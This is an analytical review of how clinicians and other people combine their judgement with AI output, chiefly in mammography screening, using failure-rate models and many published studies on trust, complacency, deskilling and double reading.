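Campagner and colleagues call a result "synergy" when the final answers are more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. This happened in the spinal, colitis and colorectal studies, where the clinicians were at first slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the final answers fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can prevent synergy by "eroding human corrective intervention", so that people no longer catch its mistakes.

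Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in the four studies without synergy were good at resisting the AI's mistakes but also resisted its correct answers. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85–91% of the time, compared with 78% and 64% in the colitis and colorectal studies, which did have synergy. In the bleeding study, for example, clinicians avoided 414 of the AI's mistakes but failed to use 702 of its correct answers. Encouraging such clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI could easily make their decisions worse.

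The trap is partly a matter of arithmetic. Whenever r is above zero, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with people whose r and q stay the same. The threshold is

m = r / (r + 1 − q)

This is about 0.12 for the spinal and colorectal studies and 0.14 for the colitis study, while their AIs failed on 20–27% of cases. If the AIs failed on only 10% of cases and people reacted to them as before, all three groups would fall into the trap. Their decisions would still improve, since t is positive in each study, but more slowly than the AI.

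Seven studies are too few to show that a stronger AI changes how clinicians behave. The studies used different tasks, clinicians and AIs, and none gave the same group a weak AI and then a strong one.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how far wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A failure here is a wrong rating, which would not always lead to a wrong decision about recalling the patient.

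The table converts the published accuracy figures into r and q. It also gives the overall error rate when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms.

| Readers | r | q | Error rate with 30% wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Very experienced | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

Experience helped readers much more when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If the AI were perfect and r did not change, the inexperienced readers would be wrong 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 18%. Employing more experienced readers would limit the harm from a poor AI but would barely reduce the errors that remain with a perfect one.

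Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without the AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% to 39%, so q was about 0.61, almost the same as with the older prompting tool in the 2004 experiment. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated on these images slightly less often with the AI. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so a change in the readers between rounds could have contributed to the fall in sensitivity, although 32 points is a large fall.

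Wrong AI output does not always do so much damage. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, reports a gain of 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and a loss of 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students lost twice as much, 9.6 points, but gained about the same.

### Flags that screening programmes dismissed

In routine screening, most women whom an AI flags are healthy, so radiologists have to dismiss most of its flags. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI and two radiologists assessed nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed everyone flagged by any of the three. Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone were recalled, against 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Yet among the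 recalled women, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

This suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. Dembrower and colleagues point out that the AI may instead have picked up signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. Either way, the figures do not give r, because r depends on how many of the dismissed women had cancer, which becomes known only with time.

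Readers in a British study were about as reluctant. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 examinations for additional review. Readers recalled 55 of the women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers. By contrast, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 "safety net" alerts an AI showed them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

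Even a high acceptance rate leaves r uncertain. If one in a hundred of the 1,156 alerts the German radiologists rejected was for a real cancer, they would have dismissed about 12 cancers and found 204, so r would be 0.05. If one in ten was for a real cancer, r would be 0.36.

### Cancers that came to light later

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*) could count the dismissed cancers because they used old mammograms from two British centres and knew what had happened to the women over the following three years. In British screening, two readers assess each woman, and arbitration settles disagreements. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI from Google and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. One of the centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall.

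Of the 45,602 women, 723 had cancer, found at that screening, between screenings or at the next screening three years later. The number the AI flagged can be calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was originally found | Women with cancer | Flagged by the AI | Flagged but not recalled | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 332 | 13 | 0.04 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 37 | 28 | 0.76 |
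| At the next screening | 235 | 68 | 52 | 0.76 |
| All | 723 | 437 | 93 | 0.21 |

The AI flagged more than a quarter of the cancers that the programme had originally found only later. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged about a third of these cancers, compared with about one in seven for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8% and 6%. The arbitrators had dismissed most of the early warnings, so the AI's advantage largely disappeared.

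The contrast between 0.04 and 0.76 is partly built in, because the first group consists of cancers that radiologists had already recalled once. It still matters for the bound. A better AI would mainly add flags to the later cancers, since it already flags 94% of the others. If it flagged all 723 women and the readers dismissed the same share in each group as before, they would miss

(352 × 0.04 + 371 × 0.76) / 723 = 0.41

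of the cancers. The pooled r of 0.21 would therefore be far too optimistic as a floor. With the present AI, the readers missed 51%. Even 0.41 may be too low, because the later cancers that the AI overlooked are probably harder to see than those it flagged, and some may not have been visible at all.

A better AI might also lower r by marking cancers more accurately. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 dismissed cases. In 36 of these, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked only the wrong place, which counts as a machine failure under the stricter definition of success for the older prompting tools. But wrong marks do not explain most of the dismissals. The AI correctly located roughly 57 of the later cancers, and the readers dismissed at least 35 of them.

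False marks may have distracted the readers from the correct ones. The dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Three quarters of the dismissed cases had earlier mammograms, which the readers could consult but the AI could not. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so readers may have had good reason to overrule the AI.

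The readers' scepticism also had benefits. They correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

### Do readers dismiss a mark because it came from an AI?

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this by having four radiologists examine marked mammograms from 220 women. Either an AI or another radiologist had made the marks, and the four were told which for only a random half of the cases.

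The second reader dismissed the cancer in 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had marked it, so r was 0.04. The second reader also missed it in 32 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, so q was 0.62. These figures combine human and AI first readers, but all 13 dismissed marks were the AI's, so r was zero for human first readers. For the AI, which read first in about half of the cases, r was roughly 0.08.

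The radiologists knew that the mark came from an AI in only seven of the 13 dismissals, so distrust of AI cannot explain all of them. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which may have been hard to judge. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists (its specificity was 71.5%, against their 84.5%), and a correct mark may look less convincing next to a false one.

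Knowing who had made the marks did help radiologists correct the first reader's errors. They corrected 19.1% when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The experiment had only 13 dismissals, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the AI's name on r.

### When people follow correct advice well

The law students had one of the lowest values of r. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were wrong 6.3% of the time with the assistant and 11.6% without it, while the assistant alone was wrong 7.3% of the time. Worledge and colleagues also found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so q was below 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 1 as the highest possible value of q gives a tighter lower limit:

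r ≥ (0.063 − 0.5 × 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) = 0.029

The upper limit is 0.068. The students therefore rejected or overlooked between about 3% and 7% of the correct recommendations.

One likely reason is that they could check a recommendation by reading the passage it cited. The case files averaged 55 pages, and the assistant reduced errors most clearly on requirements that involve searching them for specific facts. A box on a mammogram also saves searching, but the reader still has to judge whether the shape inside it is cancer. Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without its citations, so their experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed.

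Even when r is small, a perfect machine can leave a large share of the errors. The fraction that would remain is r / P, which for the law students is at least 0.029 / 0.063, or nearly half. In the colorectal study r was similar, but only 28% of the errors would remain, because the endoscopists followed the AI so readily that four fifths of their wrong diagnoses came after it had been wrong.

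## When does the straight-line model remain a good guide?

Strigini and colleagues expected the straight line to be a good guide only for small changes in m. If readers notice that the machine has become more dependable, they may unconsciously pay less attention, which would change r and q. In screening, though, the line might hold for larger changes in m. Cancers are rare and the machine misses few of them, so readers may not see enough misses to notice that the miss rate has dropped.

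### Are small changes safe?

If r and q change with m, the slope includes (1 − m) × (change in r per unit of m) and m × (change in q per unit of m) as well as t. For a small improvement, leaving out these two terms causes only a small error in the forecast, but the forecast gain is also small, so the error stays about the same as a share of the gain.

In the example with m = 0.10, r = 0.14 and q = 0.50, t is 0.36. If readers dismiss another 0.4 percentage points of the correct marks for every percentage point taken off m, the term for r is 0.90 × (−0.4) = −0.36, which cancels t. The system then gains practically nothing from a better machine, whether the improvement is small or large.

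A small change is therefore safe only if readers barely react to it, so the first claim depends on the second, that readers won't notice. A rough calculation supports the second claim. A reader who examines 14,400 mammograms a year, of which 7 in 1,000 show cancer, sees about 100 cancers. Lowering m from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the number of cancers the machine fails to mark from ten a year to five. If the reader finds half of those, she finds about five of the machine's misses in the year before the upgrade and two or three in the year after. If the misses occur at random, there is nearly a one in four chance that she will find at least as many in the second year as in the first.

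The 2004 study with many tool failures also provides some direct evidence, since some readers did not notice that the tool was missing far more cancers than usual.

This argument covers only what readers can learn from the machine's misses. They may also hear about the upgrade from the manufacturer, and they would quickly notice a change in the number of false prompts, which appear on most films. In other jobs, people discover the machine's mistakes much sooner. A programmer may find out within minutes that an AI assistant has written faulty code.

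### How much do reactions have to change?

The table shows what could happen when m falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

| Readers' reactions | m | r | q | P(system failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.176 |
| No change | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.158 |
| Search less carefully for unmarked cancers | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.176 |
| Dismiss more correct marks | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.177 |
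| Dismiss fewer correct marks | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.139 |
| Search less carefully and dismiss fewer correct marks | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.157 |

To wipe out the gain, q would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.86, which would be a huge loss of attention. A rise of only two percentage points in r would have the same effect. After the upgrade, the machine marks 950 of every 1,000 cancers and leaves 50 unmarked. A change in r affects the 950 and a change in q affects only the 50, so a one-point change in r has 19 times the effect of a one-point change in q.

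If readers trust the marks more, the failure probability can fall below the old lower bound of 0.14. With r at 0.12, it is 0.139, and a perfect machine would reduce it to 0.12. In the last row, both reactions have changed a lot, but the total failure probability is almost exactly what the straight line predicted. A clinic that checked only this total would wrongly conclude that its readers had stayed the same.

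As the machine gets closer to perfect, readers' inattention to unmarked cancers matters less. At m = 0.05, the system would fail on 18.3% of cases if readers missed every unmarked cancer, which is worse than before the upgrade. At m = 0.01, it would fail on only 14.9%, close to the 14.4% that the straight-line model predicts.

### Attention to a machine that rarely fails

Research on "automation complacency" suggests that q will rise. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people who monitor a highly reliable system check it less as its failure rate drops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who take a shortcut when supervising AI coding agents by assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

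Does seeing the machine fail make people more careful again? In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two contained an error that made the automated checks fail, and two contained a "silent" error that passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still left the silent error in place in 43 of 71 tasks, which makes q about 0.61. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

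When a silent error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more vigilant but that the effect fades fast. The evidence is thin, since the 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants fixed silent errors about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

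If vigilance does fade after a single success, the line may bend less than expected. A machine that fails on one case in ten already produces long runs of successes, so most of the extra vigilance would be gone before the next failure. Doubling the length of those runs would have little further effect on q.

Complacency bends the line only if it changes when the machine improves. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways in which a tool can cause people to miss things, some of which don't depend on how often it fails. People may put in less effort just because the tool is there, as they sometimes do when they share a task with colleagues. Examining the tool's output also takes time that they could have spent searching. The measured r and q already include any harm of this kind, and an upgrade won't necessarily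 add to it.

Even without a machine, people who search images miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* cites research that found the effect in expert mammogram readers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds airport security staff and drivers. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images for training AI missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. As targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

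A better machine makes unmarked cancers rarer without changing how common cancer is. In the example with 7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, halving m reduces the frequency of unmarked cancers from about one film in 1,400 to one in 2,900. If readers treat the search for unmarked cancers as a separate task, q could rise as those cancers become rarer. Results for targets in one image out of ten can't show whether this effect keeps growing at such low rates.

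The low-prevalence effect is a bigger problem for anyone who measures r and q in a trial full of cancers and applies them to a clinic. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. If readers demand more evidence in the clinic, both r and q will be higher. Feedback matters too. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, found that people missed fewer cancers after being falsely told they had missed some, but raised more false alarms. When the false feedback also covered false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

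### Trust, distrust and outdated experience

If people trust a better machine more, they should accept more of its correct marks and search less for what it missed, so r would fall and q would rise. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly people react to a machine's error rate. The study showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, and the tool failed one, three or five times depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

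The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. At the success rates shown in the demonstration, the chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. That value fell by 20 cents from the first group to the last, while the bids fell by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than in the demonstration. Still, they had seen a summary of its results and reacted mildly to a fivefold difference in errors. Readers would probably react even less to a modest, unannounced upgrade.

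Errors sometimes have a stronger effect. Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which people's trust in a tool dropped sharply once they became aware of its errors. In one of these studies, people who learned the reasons for the errors were more likely to keep following the tool's advice.

Experience with the old machine can also mislead readers about the new one. Gagan Bansal and colleagues examined this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), which Kong and colleagues cite as evidence that a more capable AI can make the team do worse. People learn when to distrust an AI, and an update can move its errors to cases where they have learned to trust it. Suppose a machine misses 10% of cancers, all in dense tissue, and readers have learned to search dense films so carefully that q is only 0.30. An update lowers the misses to 5%, but they are now all in fatty tissue, where readers rely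 on the machine and q is 0.90. If r stays at 0.14, the system's failure probability rises from 0.156 to 0.178.

This harm can fade as readers learn the new pattern, but they may learn it slowly. A reader can notice at the time that the tool has missed a cancer only by finding the cancer without help. As Alberdi and colleagues point out, readers therefore learn to recognise the tool's failures mainly in situations where they are reliable themselves and need the tool least.

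### Does using a machine erode skill?

Readers may also change because they have used a machine for a long time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

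The rate was 25.3% with the AI switched on, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*. The senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggested that the findings could affect how to interpret earlier trials in which doctors did better with AI than without it. Using AI during those trials may have made the doctors' unaided work worse, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. However, the Polish study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

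*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
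| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. A modest loss of skill is still possible, especially as three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors also tend to improve with practice, which could hide such a loss.

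The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

If mammogram readers lost some of their unaided skill, the main effect would be to raise q, since they have only that skill to rely on when the machine misses a cancer. The loss would come from using a machine at all, so a lower m would not necessarily make it worse.

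### Fewer misses in exchange for more false alarms

The straight-line model is most likely to fail when designers reduce m the easy way, by lowering the program's threshold. A detection program typically gives each suspicious area a score and marks those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the program mark more cancers, but also more healthy tissue. Readers will notice the extra marks on healthy tissue within a day, though they would not notice a change in the miss rate that quickly.

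Alberdi and colleagues explain how the extra prompts can lead to missed cancers:

- Readers learn that most prompts are false and may dismiss a correct one, particularly when obviously false ones surround it. This raises r.
- Examining every prompt takes time and concentration, which leaves less for searching the rest of the film. This raises q.
- A screening programme can recall only so many women. If the tool leads readers to recall more women with marked films, they may demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone else. This also raises q.

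Readers can react in any of these ways without trusting the tool too much. The last reaction may even be sensible, because readers can miss some cancers they would have found without the tool and still miss fewer in total.

Alberdi and colleagues found many instances in which a reader did worse with the tool than without it on a cancer that the tool had correctly prompted. They also describe an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues varied the prompts that seven radiologists saw. When the prompts marked fewer of the cancers and more of the healthy tissue, the radiologists missed more of the unprompted cancers. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the false prompts from that of the missing ones. Fenton and colleagues studied ordinary practice at 43 American centres, covering over 200,000 patients. Readers with a detection tool recalled more women and ordered more biopsies but found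 hardly any more cancers.

In the example, halving m lowers the system's failure probability by 0.018 if r does not change. If the extra false prompts lead readers to dismiss 16% of correct marks instead of 14%, the whole gain disappears.

### Two kinds of unchanged reader

So far, an unchanged reader has meant one whose r and q stay fixed. It could also mean one who keeps the same rule for weighing the machine's evidence. If a better machine supplies stronger evidence, that rule will lead the reader to accept more of its correct advice, and r will fall.

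Readers do seem to weigh evidence in this way. Alberdi and colleagues quote a conversation in which a reader says, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and then decides to recall the patient. The reader had already seen the feature, and the prompt was enough to change the decision.

Kong and colleagues analyse what follows when a person uses a fixed rule to choose between two equally likely answers. The person and the AI each have evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. The person multiplies each party's log-likelihood ratio by a weight, adds the two results and chooses the answer the total favours.

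Let H and A be the capabilities of the human and the AI, which measure how informative their evidence is. Alone, the human is right with probability Φ(√(H/2)) and the AI with probability Φ(√(A/2)), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. With weights v for the human's evidence and w for the AI's, the final answer is right with probability Φ(s), where

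s = (v × H + w × A) / √(2 × (v² × H + w² × A + 2 × v × w × λ × A))

The top of the fraction is the average strength of the weighted evidence for the right answer, and the bottom is its random variation. The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice.

Suppose there is no overlap (λ = 0), and the human gives full weight to their own evidence and a quarter of that to the AI's (v = 1, w = 0.25). As A grows, s approaches √(A/2), which has no upper limit. Accuracy therefore tends to 1 and the lower bound disappears, even though the human still uses the same rule, which gives the AI too little weight.

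The next table applies the model to a human who is wrong 24% of the time without help (H = 1).

| A | m | r | q | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.166 | 0.29 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.32 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.34 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.002 |

An analyst who measured r and q with the first AI would conclude that the error rate could never fall below 0.166, but with the second AI it is 0.103. The straight-line model fails badly here because r falls as the AI's evidence gets stronger.

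This happens only if people can tell how strong the AI's evidence is. Kong and colleagues assume that the AI passes on everything relevant about its evidence, for example as a probability or an explanation. A plain mark on a film carries much less information. Suppose the same human treats any mark as multiplying the odds of cancer by about 2.7, and the lack of a mark as dividing them by the same number. If the human's evidence and the machine's do not overlap, the human misses 8% of marked cancers and 50% of unmarked ones, however often the machine fails. A fixed rule for plain marks therefore gives a fixed r and q, and the bound remains. To benefit more from a better machine, the human would have to give its marks more weight.

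Overlap can cause improvements to a weak AI to lower the final accuracy. Let λ be 0.9, and suppose the human takes the AI's evidence at full weight, unaware that they already have most of it. Alone, the human is right 76.0% of the time. As the AI improves from guessing to being right 65% of the time, the final accuracy falls to 75.1%. It returns to 76.0% only when the AI is right about 74% of the time. The loss is less than one percentage point and occurs only with weak AIs. Overlap also doesn't bring back the lower bound, because the shared evidence can't exceed what the human has, so it becomes a smaller part of the AI's evidence as the AI improves.

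### How much weight do people give an AI?

Kong and colleagues estimated the weight from ChatBench, a dataset of answers from 643 online workers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the response of one of two AI models, and then gave a final answer. The estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the workers.

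| | Workers' final accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Without help, the workers were right 61.2% of the time. They improved greatly with either AI, but gave its evidence only 0.285 of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The workers never saw that figure, so some of the shortfall may not be due to distrust.

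When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker switched to the AI's answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right switched 92% of the time and raised final accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which was not available to the rule.

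The workers behaved much the same with both models. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in improvement to the AIs' capabilities, although the confidence interval is wide (68% to 148%). This is encouraging for anyone forecasting the effect of a better AI. But each worker used only one model, so the data do not show how people adapt when their own AI improves.

We also can't tell from the results which kind of unchanged reader the workers were. If r and q were the same with both models, the two error rates imply that r was about 0.08 and q about 0.66, so a perfect AI would still leave about 8% of answers wrong. If the workers instead kept to a fixed weight and could judge the strength of the AI's evidence, a perfect AI would leave almost no answers wrong. A straight line fits any two points, so testing whether r and q stayed the same would take at least a third AI.

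### When to trust the line

An analyst can check a forecast by calculating how far r would have to rise to cancel the gain. The required rise is the forecast gain divided by 1 − m, using the new value of m. In the main example, it is 0.018 / 0.95, or about two percentage points. In the experiment with 50 readers, the miss rate on marked cancers was only 1.6 points lower with prompts than without, so a shift of two points would be large for that tool but possible.

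For the difficult cancers in the two-class example, a tenfold improvement lowers m from 0.41 to 0.041 and reduces the failure probability by 0.185. To cancel that reduction, r would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.59. The line therefore predicts whether a large improvement on such cases will help more reliably than whether a small one will, even though readers are more likely to notice a large improvement.

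The forecast is most trustworthy under these conditions:

- The new machine produces about as many false prompts as the old one and displays its marks in the same way.
- Readers rarely discover the machine's misses, and nobody tells them that the new version is much better.
- The values of r and q come from readers who have used the machine for months, in a setting where cancer is about as rare as in the clinic.
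- The analyst has measured r and q separately for easy and difficult cases, and the machine does not start to fail on cases where readers have learned to rely on it.
- The machine gives plain marks, without scores or explanations that would show readers how strong its evidence is.

If some of these conditions do not hold, Strigini and colleagues recommend using what is known about similar tasks to guess the ranges of r and q, and then applying the equation across those ranges. In the main example, suppose r could be from 0.12 to 0.16 and q from 0.30 to 0.86. With m at 0.05, the system's failure probability would be between 0.129 and 0.195. Since the present value is 0.176, the clinic could not be sure that the better machine would reduce missed cancers.

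## What lowers the bound, if not a better machine?

Without a better machine, a clinic can train its readers to use the current one better, add another person, or stop asking readers to decide every case. Training lowers r. The other two options change the premise that one reader's failure is a failure of the whole system.

The two-class example shows how much r matters. Each row below changes one number in the field setting and leaves the others alone.

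| Change | P(system failure) | With a perfect machine as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.166 |
| Halve r on easy cases (0.14 to 0.07) | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| Halve r on difficult cases (0.40 to 0.20) | 0.177 | 0.146 |
| Halve q on easy cases (0.18 to 0.09) | 0.183 | 0.166 |
| Halve q on difficult cases (0.90 to 0.45) | 0.171 | 0.166 |

Halving r on easy cases would save 59 patients in every 1,000, compared with 23 for a perfect machine. Lowering r on easy cases from 0.14 to about 0.11 would save as many patients as a perfect machine. The machine already marks 837 of the 900 easy cancers, so a small improvement in how readers treat those marks would save many patients. Reader training should therefore start with the easy cancers, although the machine's designers should concentrate on the difficult ones.

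This assumes that readers get better at telling cancers from harmless features. They could also reduce r to zero by recalling every woman with a mark, but no screening programme could sustain that many recalls.

### Getting readers to accept correct output

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, which raises q, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, which raises r. Remedies for one often make the other worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) review several remedies with disappointing results. Showing the AI's confidence as a number or explaining which features it had used did not reliably help people judge when to trust it, and either could increase over-reliance. Contrastive explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. If the machine fails on 10% of cases, a rise of one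 percentage point in r cancels a fall of nine points in q, so a remedy with this trade-off can easily increase the overall error rate.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ten forms of help on a different task, checking whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers varied how much of this people saw. They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

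Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. It helped people when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong, so r fell without a rise in q. Adding verdicts and confidence scores led people to follow the assistant's mistakes. That is harmful when the assistant is wrong in two cases out of five, but with a machine that is wrong in one out of twenty, the same display might lower r enough to be worthwhile.

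As people got better with practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful. A clinic that chose a display after a short trial could therefore end up with the wrong one.

The British readers who overruled so many of the AI's early warnings answered a survey after the study by Warren and colleagues. Fifteen of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (small deposits of calcium, often harmless), and twelve thought it was unreliable when the woman had earlier mammograms. Warren and colleagues suggest letting the AI use earlier images, reducing its false marks, and showing what kind of abnormality it has found and how confident it is. They did not test any of these changes, and the fact-checking results are a reason for caution about showing readers the type of abnormality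 and the AI's confidence.

Reducing false marks may cause few additional missed cancers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a simulation with a stricter threshold cut the examinations flagged for extra review from 1,345 to 896 and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers. The simulation could not show whether readers would take the remaining flags more seriously.

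Feedback is harder to provide for r than for most errors. A reader who dismisses a correct mark sends the woman home, and the cancer may not be found until the next screening round, which in Britain is three years later. Practice on old films with known outcomes avoids the delay. Warren and colleagues recommend both training and feedback, but these are again proposals.

Training can also address the wrong problem. When a reader misses something, designers often blame complacency and tell readers to trust the tool less. Alberdi and colleagues argue that the cause may be different, such as a correct prompt lost among obviously false ones. Warning that reader against trusting prompts might lead them to dismiss even more of the correct ones.

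### Reading before seeing the output

Another way to protect readers from the machine's influence is to make them decide first. The German screening software did this with its "safety net". According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the radiologist first read the films without marks. If the radiologist judged them normal but the AI found them highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious location, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

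With this procedure, for a reader to miss a cancer that the AI has found, they must first overlook or misjudge it and then reject the alert. If readers initially miss 20% of these cancers and reject half of the alerts about them, r is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The AI cannot cause a reader to reverse a correct recall, because a reader who has decided to recall the woman never sees an alert. But in the seven clinical datasets, the bigger problem was clinicians keeping a wrong first answer, and having to commit to a first answer may encourage that.

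Reading first should also keep q down, since readers search before they know whether the AI has found anything. The German software lost part of this advantage because it labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the list of films to read. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on films without a label or alert, though some of the difference may be because the films labelled "normal" were easier to read.

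Alberdi and colleagues warn that requiring a recorded first decision can backfire because the extra step leaves readers less time to search. It also doesn't help with readers who let a borderline feature pass because they expect the tool to prompt it if it matters.

### A second reader

Suppose two readers examine each case with the machine's output, and a recall by either is enough. The system then fails only if both readers fail. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be their failure rates on case x when the machine is right, and suppose that on any given case they err independently. With a perfect machine, the failure probability is

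E[r₁ × r₂] = E[r₁] × E[r₂] + cov(r₁, r₂)

This is the same mathematics that Littlewood and Miller used for pairs of programs. In the two-class example, with two equally good readers, it gives

0.9 × 0.14² + 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.034

compared with 0.166 for one reader. If the readers' errors were independent over the whole population, the figure would be 0.166², or 0.028. With the present machine, adding the second reader lowers the failure probability from 0.189 to 0.061, where full independence would give 0.036.

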